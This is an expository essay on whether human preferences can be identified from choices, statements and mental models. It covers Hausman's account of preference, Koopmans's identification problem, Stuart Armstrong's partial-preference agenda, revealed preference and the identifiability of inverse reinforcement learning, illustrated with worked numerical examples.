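# Whether human preferences can be identified from behaviour, brain data and the mind's own models

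## What it means to identify a preference

A preference is a judgement that one situation is better than another. Economists, doctors, pollsters and software designers all try to work out people's preferences, whether about lunches, jobs or election results. None of them can observe a preference directly, so they infer it from what people buy, what people say or recordings of brain activity. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a latent variable, meaning one that is part of the model but has to be inferred from other data.

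The identification problem is how much unlimited evidence could reveal about what a person wants. If two accounts of a person's wants predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind will not show which is right. Economists encountered this problem early in the twentieth century while studying markets, and machine learning researchers encountered it again when they tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

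### Preference as comparative evaluation

English speakers use the word "prefer" in several senses. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman separates four of them in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, at the start of his book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense that it enjoys the beef more. A politician prefers one health policy to another if she judges it superior, whatever she enjoys. A hiring rule gives preference to a group if it improves that group's chances. A diner prefers soup to salad, in the waiter's sense, if she picks the soup knowing she can have either. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean the politician's kind of preference, which is a comparative evaluation, and that they should.

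Hausman calls a preference a "total subjective comparative evaluation", and his paper *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) explains each word. An evaluation is a ranking that influences choice, wherever the ranking came from and whether or not it is sensible. It is comparative because it ranks one alternative against another, whereas a person can simply want coffee, or want both coffee and tea. It is subjective because it ranks the alternatives as the person understands them. It is total because it takes in everything the person finds relevant, so nothing influences the choice except the person's preferences, beliefs and constraints.

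A partial evaluation, by contrast, ranks things by a single criterion. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds and favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total ranking, she would have had to weigh these against each other. Stuart Armstrong's related idea of a "partial preference" is a judgement, inside a person's model of the world, about whether changing one respect and holding the rest fixed makes things better or worse. Hausman does not think that anyone has a complete and consistent total ranking of everything. He treats that as an idealisation, tolerable when the alternatives are few and familiar.

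Angner (2018) objects in *What Preferences Really Are* that economics needs no explicit definition of preference, and some philosophers would rather equate preferences with actual or hypothetical choices than with anything mental. Hausman's account is still the useful one for the question of identification, because it separates several things that are easily confused.

A choice is an event, and a preference is one of its causes. A voter chooses how to vote, usually because of a preference about who wins, an outcome she cannot choose. A preference also differs from pleasure and personal advantage. Someone can prefer that a party regain the Senate while knowing that the result will not affect her interests. Economists once explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how they moved away from that view. Vilfredo Pareto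 argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, but most economists did not go that far.

A utility function is a bookkeeping device for preferences. It assigns a number $u(x)$ to each situation $x$ so that $u(x) > u(y)$ exactly when the person prefers $x$ to $y$. Utility in this sense is not a substance that people try to accumulate. For decisions that unfold over many steps, researchers in machine learning use a reward function instead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write $R(s,a,s')$ for the reward of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and score a whole course of events by the sum

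$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an evening of dull revision worth −1 followed by a good exam worth 5 scores 3.5, and beats an evening out worth 2 followed by nothing. The reward function attaches numbers to single steps; preferences between whole courses of events follow from the sums. The full rule of what an agent does in every state is its policy, and the attempt to work back from a policy to a reward function goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning.

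### Judging a situation through a model of it

Suppose a man walks home from the station along the main road every night. An alley behind the shops would halve the walk, but he wrongly believes that robbers wait there.

A man who takes a long main road instead of a short alley is comparing the road with the alley as he pictures it. An observer with a map and the crime figures sees him pass up a short safe route for a long safe one, and might conclude that he likes walking, although he never compared two safe routes. His picture of the alley is part of his world model, his internal representation of how things are and what would follow from what. People have little choice but to judge options this way, because most options matter for what they lead to, which a person can only anticipate when deciding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even whether someone prefers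 a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.

Hausman illustrates the same gap with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio and goes to Bella Napoli only because he wrongly thinks Vesuvio has shut for the day. Someone who saw only the two men eating there couldn't tell that their preferences are opposite.

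### When data identify something

Economists worked out the general form of this difficulty while studying supply and demand. The price of a good and the quantity sold settle where the demand line crosses the supply line. Both lines shift from one period to the next for reasons that nobody records, so an observer trying to recover them sees only the points where they crossed. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. Every data point satisfies both original equations, so it also satisfies the mixture. As long as the mixture's slopes are plausible, no number of observations can show that it isn't the true demand equation.

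Koopmans called two such hypotheses observationally equivalent because they generate the same probability distribution over everything the observer could record. The data identify a quantity when all the equivalent hypotheses that the model allows agree on its value. A richer kind of record or a stricter model can therefore identify a quantity that was not identified before. In Koopmans's next example, the observer also records rainfall, which affects how much farmers supply but has no direct effect on how much buyers want. Any mixture that includes the supply equation now contains rainfall, which a demand equation cannot, so the prankster can no longer fake demand, though he can still fake supply. A choice depends on both what a person wants and what he believes, much as a market outcome depends on both demand and supply. Something that shifted his beliefs without changing his wants would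 therefore help identify his preferences, as rainfall helps identify demand.

Noise and small samples are a separate problem, which more data can reduce. Suppose that on the nights when a bus is waiting the man takes the road seven times out of ten. Ten nights leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points on that frequency, and a thousand nights bring it down to about 1.4. But even a precise estimate of how often he walks can't tell us why he does, if the candidate explanations all predict seven in ten. To keep the two problems apart, Koopmans assumed that the observer knows the probabilities exactly, as if from an infinite sample, and then considered what would remain unknown.

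Data often narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its exact value. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, gives the example of a survey that records only the share of their budget that people spend on food. If the average is 30 per cent, the average share for clothing lies somewhere between 0 and 70 per cent, and a larger survey of food spending will not narrow that range. Lewbel calls the values that remain possible the identified set. The quantity is fully identified, or point identified, when the set has a single member, and only partially identified otherwise. Assumptions can shrink the set, but if an assumption is false, the smaller set may exclude the true value.

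### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some ambiguity about preferences does not matter. Suppose the man's choices among three ways home fit the utilities 3 for the road, 2 for the bus and 1 for the alley. They fit 35, 25 and 15 equally well. The second set is the first multiplied by ten with five added, so the two differ only in scale and zero point, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. Amin and Singh (2016) make the same point about rewards in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent behaves identically in every environment whether its true rewards are (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so the difference is only a matter of units.

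Whether a rescaling is harmless depends on what the numbers are for. The utilities 9, 4 and 1 also put the road first and the alley last. But offer the man a coin toss between the road and the alley, with the bus as the sure alternative. If he goes by average utility, the first set makes him indifferent (the toss averages 2, and so does the bus), while the squared set makes him take the toss, at 5 against 4. Someone who only wants his ranking can use either set, and someone who has to choose gambles for him cannot. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let $f(R)$ stand for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for whatever the user means to compute from it. The data suffice for the purpose if, for the true reward function $R^*$ and any candidate $R'$,

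$$f(R') = f(R^*) \implies g(R') = g(R^*).$$

For a preference to be identified, all the candidates that fit the data must lead to the same result. If they do, the user can pick any of them.

The alley fails this test. Suppose an observer knows that the three routes, as the man sees them, are worth 3, 2 and 1. On the first hypothesis, he values a safe walk through the alley at 4 because it is short, but believes there is a one-in-eight chance of an attack, which he values at −20. The alley is then worth $\tfrac{7}{8}\times 4 - \tfrac{1}{8}\times 20 = 1$ to him. On the second, he knows the alley is safe but dislikes its smell, so he values it at 1. Both hypotheses predict the same choice from any selection of the three routes. If his choices are partly random, with probabilities that depend on these three values, both also predict the same probabilities. Yet a friend who knows the alley is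 safe and is leading him home should take it on the first hypothesis and avoid it on the second.

Between these two lies a whole curve of other candidates. If he puts the chance of an attack at $p$, a safe alley must be worth

$$v = \frac{1+20p}{1-p}$$

to him for the sums to come out right, and his choices are equally compatible with every point on the curve. This is partial identification in miniature: the data tie $v$ to $p$ and fix neither. They may still be enough. The value $v$ stays below 3, the worth of the road, as long as $p$ is under 2/23, or about 9 per cent. A friend who could establish only that the man thinks an attack very unlikely, say one chance in twenty at most, would know to keep to the road without ever learning $v$ exactly.

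### Three unknowns and four kinds of evidence

The first two hypotheses assume that the man acts sensibly on what he wants and believes, but people do not always do so. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model could predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still fail to identify what he values. Similarly, the man on the main road might know that the alley is safe and prefer the shorter walk, but feel an old fear at the corner that lowers the alley's value by 3 just as he decides. This third hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as the other two.

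| Hypothesis | Worth of a safe walk through the alley | Chance of attack he believes in | Effect of fear at the corner | Number that governs his choice | Better way home, given a safe alley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is mistaken about the danger | 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | Alley |
| He dislikes the alley | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Road |
| He fails to act on what he wants | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | Alley |

A person's behaviour depends on what they want, what they believe, and how well they act on both. An observer who has only the behaviour cannot determine all three, because different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour.

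Researchers infer preferences from choices, statements, response times and brain recordings. Seeing the man make the same choice on more nights doesn't help distinguish the three hypotheses, but seeing him choose in a different situation can. If someone convinces him that the alley is safe and he then starts using it, the first hypothesis becomes much more likely relative to the other two. His own statements might separate the second from the third, since a man who dislikes the smell has no reason to regret taking the long way round. But making a statement is itself an action, which also depends on his wants and beliefs. As Hausman notes, even to conclude that Amy believes P from her saying "I believe that P", one has to assume that she aims to tell the truth. A long pause at the corner, or a burst of activity in some region of the man's brain, might likewise come from fear, from doubt or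 from valuing the two routes almost equally, and researchers have to establish which before they can count the measurement as evidence about preference.

The other way to break the tie is to make assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a policy $\pi$ as a function of a discount factor $\beta$, a reward function $r$ and beliefs $p$ about what actions lead to, so that $\pi = f(\beta, r, p)$. It frames identification as whether $f$ can be inverted to give a single answer. Researchers often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The paper calls this a strong identifying assumption. For the man on the main road, it rules out the first row of the table, and assuming that he acts without error rules out the third. The only answer left is that he dislikes the alley. That answer is false, because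 he is in fact mistaken about the robbers, and a friend who relied on it would keep taking him the long way home.

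## Judgements of better and worse inside a person's world model

The three accounts of the man who avoids the alley predict the same walks home but describe different thoughts. He may be thinking of robbers, of a bad smell, or of a safe walk he cannot bring himself to take. In a research agenda and shorter posts, mostly from 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed looking for preferences in such thoughts rather than in the walks. His basic unit is the partial preference, which compares situations in only one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor and wanting to stay out of an alley for fear of being mugged.

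Armstrong turned to world models because of a theorem that behaviour alone cannot determine the preferences of an agent who makes mistakes, even if the observer favours simple explanations. Two people can behave alike but model the world differently, so their models are additional evidence about their preferences. Someone still has to decide that the judgements of better and worse in a person's model, rather than habits or reflexes, are what the person wants. Armstrong accepts that this is a normative assumption, because observation cannot settle what counts as a preference.

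### Other things being equal

Logicians had studied judgements of this form for decades. A woman who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella does not prefer every situation with a raincoat to every situation with an umbrella. She prefers it other things being equal, or *ceteris paribus*. Georg Henrik von Wright made this a principle of his *The Logic of Preference* (1963), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) recounts. Write $p > q$ for "$p$ is preferred to $q$", and let $r$ be any fact that neither $p$ nor $q$ mentions. His principle of amplification is then

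$$p > q \iff (p \wedge r) > (q \wedge r) \ \text{ and } \ (p \wedge \neg r) > (q \wedge \neg r).$$

The preference has to hold both when $r$ is true of both options and when it is false of both. *Everything Else Being Equal* (Van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) illustrates this with boots. The woman who prefers the raincoat to the umbrella might well take the umbrella with boots over the raincoat without them. That doesn't count against her preference, because the options also differ in whether she has boots.

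It is hard to say which other things have to be equal. In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. Let $r$ be "the red wine is poisoned". Under amplification, he then prefers red only if he would take poisoned red over wholesome white, and hardly anyone's preference between wines would meet that standard. If $r$ is instead "the wine he drinks is poisoned", amplification doesn't require comparing poisoned red with wholesome white, so he can still count as preferring red. To solve this problem, Van Benthem and colleagues choose a list of facts and compare only situations that agree on every fact in it. They distinguish this from a looser reading, "all else being normal", on which the man's preference doesn't extend to poisoned bottles.

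Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, derived such preferences from a ranking of complete alternatives, each of which specifies everything that matters in the context. On Hansson's definition, $p$ is at least as good as $q$ if, in every relevant pair of alternatives, the one representing $p$ is at least as good as the one representing $q$. A separate function picks out the relevant pairs. Armstrong works in the opposite direction, starting from small comparisons like that of $p$ with $q$, because he thinks they are all that people have in their heads.

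### The first definition

Armstrong (2019), in *Partial preferences and models*, describes a possible world by the values of a long list of variables. A partial model divides the description in two. The foreground variables, $Y$, are the ones the person is thinking about, and the background variables, $Z$, are the rest. A map combines any $y$ in $Y$ with any $z$ in $Z$ into a whole world, written here as $(y,z)$. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the judgement that

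$$(y^+, z) \text{ is better than } (y^-, z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z.$$

For someone who wishes to be rich rather than poor, $Y$ is wealth, $y^+$ is being rich and $y^-$ is being poor. Suppose the background contains only two facts, whether she is healthy and whether she has friends. There are eight possible worlds, four rich and four poor. Her partial preference ranks each rich world above the poor world with the same background, which makes four comparisons. Eight worlds form 28 pairs, so her partial preference leaves the other 24 open. These include the choice between being rich but ill and being poor but healthy, a kind of choice people find hard.

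The background $Z$ covers only the range of circumstances that the person takes for granted. When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, the GDP of Sweden and the distance of the Voyager 2 probe from Earth normally make no difference, though the probe would matter if it were about to land on him. His definition combines two readings of "other things being equal", that the background is the same on both sides of the comparison and that it is normal. The person can even be badly wrong about the background without this affecting the comparison. Someone who thinks malaria kills thousands of people a year, when it kills far more, has the same reasons to run home as someone who knows the true figure.

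The definition is meant to separate a person's judgements from their beliefs. The man at the alley is right to judge a walk with a robbery worse than the same walk without one, and is wrong only in what he believes about the robbers. If anyone could obtain a record of his partial preferences, it would keep that judgement separate from his mistaken belief.

### Two revisions

One reader found that the first definition could exclude an obvious preference for geometric reasons. Suppose the possible worlds form two Möbius bands (strips joined into a loop with a half twist), and every world on one band is better than every world on the other. Let the background be the position around the loop. Armstrong's combining map requires the surroundings of each loop to look like an untwisted ring. The half twist prevents this, so "the good band rather than the bad one" does not qualify as a partial preference.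 The reader admitted that the example was artificial, and Armstrong replied that he had already replaced the definition because of other problems.

Armstrong's *Toy model piece #1* (2019) explains the main one. The first definition handles preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, which contrasts two foreground values. It cannot express "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it cannot rank one smile below two and two below three. Armstrong therefore redefined a partial preference as a preorder, a relation $\leq$ between worlds in which every world is at least as good as itself, and $a \leq b$ and $b \leq c$ together imply $a \leq c$. A preorder can leave many pairs unranked, so worlds that differ only in the number of smiles form an ordered chain, while worlds in different chains stay incomparable.

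To assign utilities, Armstrong spaced the worlds of each chain evenly around zero. A chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, and a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. Worlds outside the preference get 0. Commenters objected that these numbers depend on how finely one divides up the worlds. For example, in the chains $a<b<c<d$ and $p<q<r$, world $d$ scores 3 and $r$ scores 2. If $p$ is split into three worlds that differ in the position of one atom, ranked by a very faint preference, the second chain has five members and $r$ scores 4. It now ranks above $d$, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Armstrong answered that one partial preference represents one mental model, in which every step counts equally, and that the atom-sized differences belong in another partial preference with a very low weight. The commenter suggested that this only postponed the work until someone had to combine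 the two, and Armstrong agreed.

A few weeks later, Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* (2019) returned to the idea of a single difference. It defines a partial preference as a one-to-one map $l$ that takes a world $x$ and makes the one change that matters, together with the judgement that $x$ is better than $l(x)$. In the ice cream example, $l$ replaces the ice cream with a kick. For "one more person is better", $l$ removes one person, and applying it repeatedly produces a chain of worlds. Two worlds $n$ steps apart in a chain of $m$ worlds differ in utility by $n/(m-1)$, so the best and worst worlds in each chain are always 1 apart. The new definition also handles cases where no single division into foreground and background works. For example, a civilisation spread across the stars could contain $10^{20}$ people and a village could not, but $l$ can remove one person from either.

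A reader asked how this definition would represent someone who prefers apples to both bananas and peaches, since a one-to-one map can turn apples into only one of them. Armstrong would count two partial preferences. That is reasonable, but it shows that the definition determines how many preferences a person has, and he had no evidence that people's minds divide them up the same way. He had written in *Toy model piece #1* that the best way to represent these models would be an empirical matter.

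### Weights and one-step hypotheticals

People hold some judgements more strongly than others. In Armstrong's *One-step hypotheticals*, a judgement is a number $J(s,t)$ for a pair of imagined states. Its sign gives the better state and its size gives the weight of the preference, with $J(s,t) = -J(t,s)$. In Armstrong's gossip example, a person imagines that two friends are sleeping together and that a third friend wrongly believes one of them is sleeping with somebody else. If she values honesty, she judges this worse than the same affair with the third friend knowing the truth. Only relative weights matter for combining preferences. Armstrong calls the weight difficult to define and gives no procedure for measuring it.

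At any moment a person makes very few of these judgements. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about their politics or their taste in music, though a question would bring either to mind at once. Armstrong therefore includes the judgements a person would make in response to a one-step hypothetical. This is a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an item on television, that makes them picture a situation and judge it. They don't have to answer aloud. The prompt has to be brief and the first in a given period, perhaps a week, so that it draws out their initial reaction without training them into a new one.

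Some prompts produce more than one judgement. Armstrong imagines that ten firefighters could save a relic from the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame, at a 10 per cent risk that all ten die. One person might immediately think that no object is worth a life, which is a simple partial preference. Another might weigh the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the firefighters' age and their acceptance of risk, and treat the gamble as equivalent to one certain death. Armstrong calls this second answer composite, and would record the separate judgements behind it rather than the verdict, which no single mental model contains.

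In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking a person many times what she would pay for a small violin. Her answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and change when the questioner mentions that the violin is handmade. To find her "true" valuation, someone must decide whether her morning or her evening self represents her better, and whether she really cares about handmade things or just likes the word. More answers would make these patterns clearer but wouldn't settle either question. Armstrong thinks that in practice the questions would change her attitude after one or two answers and taint the rest. A commenter wondered why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since people usually trust an opinion more after thinking about it.

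The method can also mislead when people are wrong about themselves. One reader objected to the rule $J(s,t) = -J(t,s)$ because he might prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Adding the day and the person's recent meals to the description of the states removes the contradiction. But Armstrong raises a harder version of the problem in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*. A man wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but believes today that he will still want apples. If asked today which fruit he will want tomorrow, he will answer wrongly, however neutral the wording. Armstrong calls this a known problem and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

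### From many judgements to one utility function

The 2019 agenda describes how to combine all this into a utility function for one person. It starts from the partial preferences that a vast number of one-step hypotheticals would bring out, with their weights. A learning algorithm groups similar preferences and extends each group to a ranking of all possible worlds by that group's own criterion, so that a fear of mugging might become an aversion to violence anywhere. The rankings go onto a common scale, and their weighted sum is the utility function. Some meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern, as when someone wants to be more generous. Other meta-preferences apply to the procedure itself, for instance by giving simple preferences extra weight. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that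 he wants a utility function because it is stable, since consistency requirements push other kinds of preference towards one anyway. The result is supposed to leave out a person's factual errors but keep their moral faults, such as bigotry.

The man with the old fear values the alley at 4 and the road at 3, but the fear takes 3 off the alley, so the road wins by 3 to 1. Suppose he also wishes that the fear did not rule him, and this meta-preference cuts the fear's weight to a fifth. The fear then takes off only 0.6, and the alley wins by 3.4 to 3. The outcome depends on the size of that cut, because the road would still win if the fear kept more than a third of its weight.

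*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), a sympathetic critique, objects that the scheme has too many hand-designed parts. It compares the scheme to early work on image recognition, in which researchers built in features that made sense to them and were then outperformed by large models with more computing power and almost no such features. The critique also argues that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, because a machine would already need a general ability to interpret people as having beliefs and goals before it could extract a partial preference and the model behind it. Finally, it questions the use of meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous in practice.

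Armstrong accepts part of this. He told the Future of Life Institute that identifying people's internal models is the most important part of the project, although most readers have stronger opinions about how to combine the preferences. In reply to a similar objection, he agreed that ordinary machine learning might acquire a human understanding of other minds if it had the right training data, but said this would not help where people's preferences are undefined. He relies on the other preferences in the sum to guard against disastrous principles. A strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh a bad extrapolation that leads there, though this depends on how the preferences are weighted.

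The most serious objection concerns extending a partial preference to all possible worlds. One commenter on the agenda wrote that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains any. He thought this was a hard philosophical problem that no standard learning technique could solve by generalising from examples. Armstrong agreed that standard techniques could not yet solve it, but assigned it to an earlier stage, which works out what a person's concepts refer to. The problem remains just as hard there, because that stage would also have to extend the concept of experience to unfamiliar systems.

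In the discussion below the critique, its author gave a more everyday example. One person wants to be healthy, and another wants to keep her organs as they are. With today's medicine they make the same choices, but if technology advanced far enough, the first might happily become a cyborg and the second would refuse. Another commenter replied that machine learning needs better generalisation anyway and will probably get it. The author answered that the training data do not determine how a model should generalise beyond them, so the missing information has to come from the people who design the model and its training.

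Armstrong went on to work on this step. His posts after the third definition include a full toy model in October 2019 and a possible preference algorithm in April 2021. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discussed how concepts survive a change of setting. Sometimes, he said, an old concept has only one real successor, as he thought was broadly true when relativity displaced Newton's physics, and sometimes it has several. If a preference rests on a concept with several successors, a complete record of the person's present judgements is compatible with each of them. Armstrong had earlier given the Future of Life Institute a political example, in which an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat. The situation half fits the category of tyranny, which people should resist, and half fits democratic politics, which they should put up with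 until the next election. He thought that people who have never considered such a case have no partial preference about it. He concluded that people should be wary of futures so strange that their moral categories break down.

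## What the choices of a rational person reveal

Armstrong turned to world models because people make mistakes. Economists and machine learning researchers usually begin with an easier case, a person who chooses well and whose beliefs the observer already knows. Even this person's choices don't fully reveal their preferences, and how much they reveal depends on whether the person is buying goods, taking gambles or making a series of decisions over time.

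### Purchases

In Samuelson's method of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Suppose coffee costs £1 and cake £2 one week, and the prices swap the next. She buys four coffees and one cake in week one, and one coffee and four cakes in week two, spending £6 each time. Each basket would have cost £9 in the week she bought the other, so her purchases don't show which she prefers.

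Now suppose she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite weeks, spending £9 each time. In both weeks the other basket would have cost £3 less. The two purchases reveal contradictory preferences, so no stable ranking explains both. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions across any number of purchases. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket A to basket B, the shopper must never have bought B when A would have cost less.

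Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some increasing, continuous and concave utility function explains it. (Concave means, roughly, that each extra helping adds less than the last.) *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that, as a result, no finite set of purchases can show that a shopper's true utility function lacks those properties. The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) assumes that some small change to what the shopper has would always be an improvement. Without that assumption, indifference between all options would explain any purchases.

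Afriat's proof builds the function from the data. It assigns each basket $x_t$, bought at prices $p_t$, a utility level $u_t$ and a positive weight $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of baskets,

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The product on the right is the extra cost of basket $s$ at the prices of week $t$. For the shopper who spent £6 each week, each basket would have cost £3 more at the other week's prices. With both weights set to 1, the inequalities require only that the two utilities differ by no more than 3, so she may favour either basket or neither. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states the general rule that, unless the purchases reveal A to be at least as good as B, some preference that fits all the purchases ranks B above A.

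The purchases do set bounds. Two coffees and two cakes would have cost £6 in either week, so she must like each of the baskets she bought at least as much as that one. Purchases at other prices would tighten the bounds. In a related setting, where people choose among uncertain prospects, *Recovering utility* (2023) proves that a suitable series of ever larger experiments makes the fitted preferences converge on the true one. The proof assumes that a true preference exists, that it is continuous and that it never favours getting less.

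### Gambles

A ranking alone does not show how far apart the options are, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that gambles can supply the distances. An observer offers the man walking home either the bus for certain or a gamble that gives him the road with probability $p$ and the alley otherwise, then adjusts $p$ until he has no preference. If he goes by average utility, at that point

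$$u(\text{bus}) = p\,u(\text{road}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{alley}).$$

The earlier coin toss was the case $p = 1/2$. Indifference at $p = 3/8$ would instead fit the utilities 9, 4 and 1. If the observer sets the utility of the alley at 0 and the road at 1, the utility of the bus is $p$, and another gamble gives the utility of each other option. Only the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so choices among gambles fix utility up to its scale and zero point, provided that the man accepts the stated odds.

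### Choices that vary from day to day

In practice people do not switch from never to always at an exact value of $p$. They choose one option more often as it becomes more attractive. The usual description of this is the logit model, which Daniel McFadden brought into the economics of choice in 1973. The probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa[u(A) - u(B)]}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the precision of the choice. At zero precision the person picks at random, and at very high precision almost always takes the better option.

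Suppose the man takes the road rather than the bus 75 per cent of the time. The odds are three to one, so $\kappa[u(A)-u(B)] = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. A precision of 1 with a utility difference of 1.10 fits his choices as well as a precision of 0.5 with a difference of 2.20. He may slightly prefer the road and choose carefully, or strongly prefer it and choose carelessly.

This matters when comparing people. Suppose Anna picks the seaside over the mountains 75 per cent of the time, and Ben picks the mountains over the seaside 90 per cent of the time. Even if their utilities share a scale, Ben may care less than Anna about which he gets. If Anna's precision is 0.5 and Ben's is 2, her utility difference is 2.20 and his is 1.10. Choice frequencies alone can't settle whose preference is stronger, but response times are one possible source of evidence.

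Within one person, the frequencies do reveal relative strengths. If the man also takes the bus over the alley 90 per cent of the time, the odds are nine to one, and since $\ln 9$ is twice $\ln 3$, the step from alley to bus is twice the step from bus to road. Skalse and colleagues note the odd consequence that noisy comparisons can be more informative than exact ones, which give only an order. However, the extra information comes from the assumed shape of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the same two frequencies make the larger step 1.9 times the smaller. If he took the bus over the alley 99 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 4.2 under the logit model and 3.4 under the normal one.

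Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. Economists often attribute it to passing influences that the person feels but the observer cannot see, which would mean the bus really was better for the man on the days he took it. A common model in machine learning gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that these two models predict exactly the same behaviour when their scales match. Other researchers treat the rarer choices as mistakes. All three accounts use the same logit formula, but overruling the man would help him only if his rarer choices were mistakes.

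### Working back from a plan to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to decisions with later consequences. Perfect behaviour reveals little about the reward, because it shows only which action is best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the extreme case of a reward that is the same whatever happens. Every action is then optimal, so this reward fits any behaviour.

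A subtler ambiguity remains even when the observer rejects such empty answers. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that an agent's best policies stay the same if its reward $R$ changes to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns any number, called a potential, to each state. This change is potential shaping. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and then loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole course of events these terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no action can alter. Every plan from a given start therefore gains or loses equally.

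Noise in the behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity. In the model of Cao and colleagues, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their total worth, which combines the immediate reward with the value of where each action leads. Write $v(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$, $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and set the noise level to 1. Cao and colleagues prove that, for every function $v$ one cares to choose, exactly one reward function produces both that $v$ and the observed policy $\pi$:

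$$R(s,a) = \ln \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

Counting unknowns shows why. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action frequencies in each state must add up to one, so the observer learns only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where potential shaping is again the only freedom left, apart from changes to the rewards for events that never happen.

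### A woman who keeps choosing the country

Suppose a woman lives either in town or in the country, and decides each year whether to stay or move. Wherever she is, she chooses the country 75 per cent of the time. Let her discount rate $\gamma$ be 0.5, and let $\varphi$ be the value of being in the country minus the value of being in town. Setting the reward for staying in town to zero, which changes nothing about her behaviour, the formula gives

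$$\ln 3 - 0.5\varphi, \qquad \ln 3 + 0.5\varphi, \qquad \varphi$$

as the rewards for moving to the country, staying there and moving back to town. Any value of $\varphi$ will do. The table shows three, followed by how often she would choose the country if her circumstances changed.

| | She likes choosing the country | She likes living in the country | She prefers town but hates moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
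| Value of $\varphi$ | 0 | 2.20 | −4.00 |
| Reward for staying in town | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving to the country | 1.10 | 0 | 3.10 |
| Reward for staying in the country | 1.10 | 2.20 | −0.90 |
| Reward for moving to town | 0 | 2.20 | −4.00 |
| Chooses the country, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chooses the country, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 75% | 85% | 47% |
| Chooses the country, $\gamma = 0.5$, three moves in four fall through | 75% | 61% | 91% |
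| Chooses the country, $\gamma = 0.8$, three moves in four fall through | 75% | 75% | 75% |

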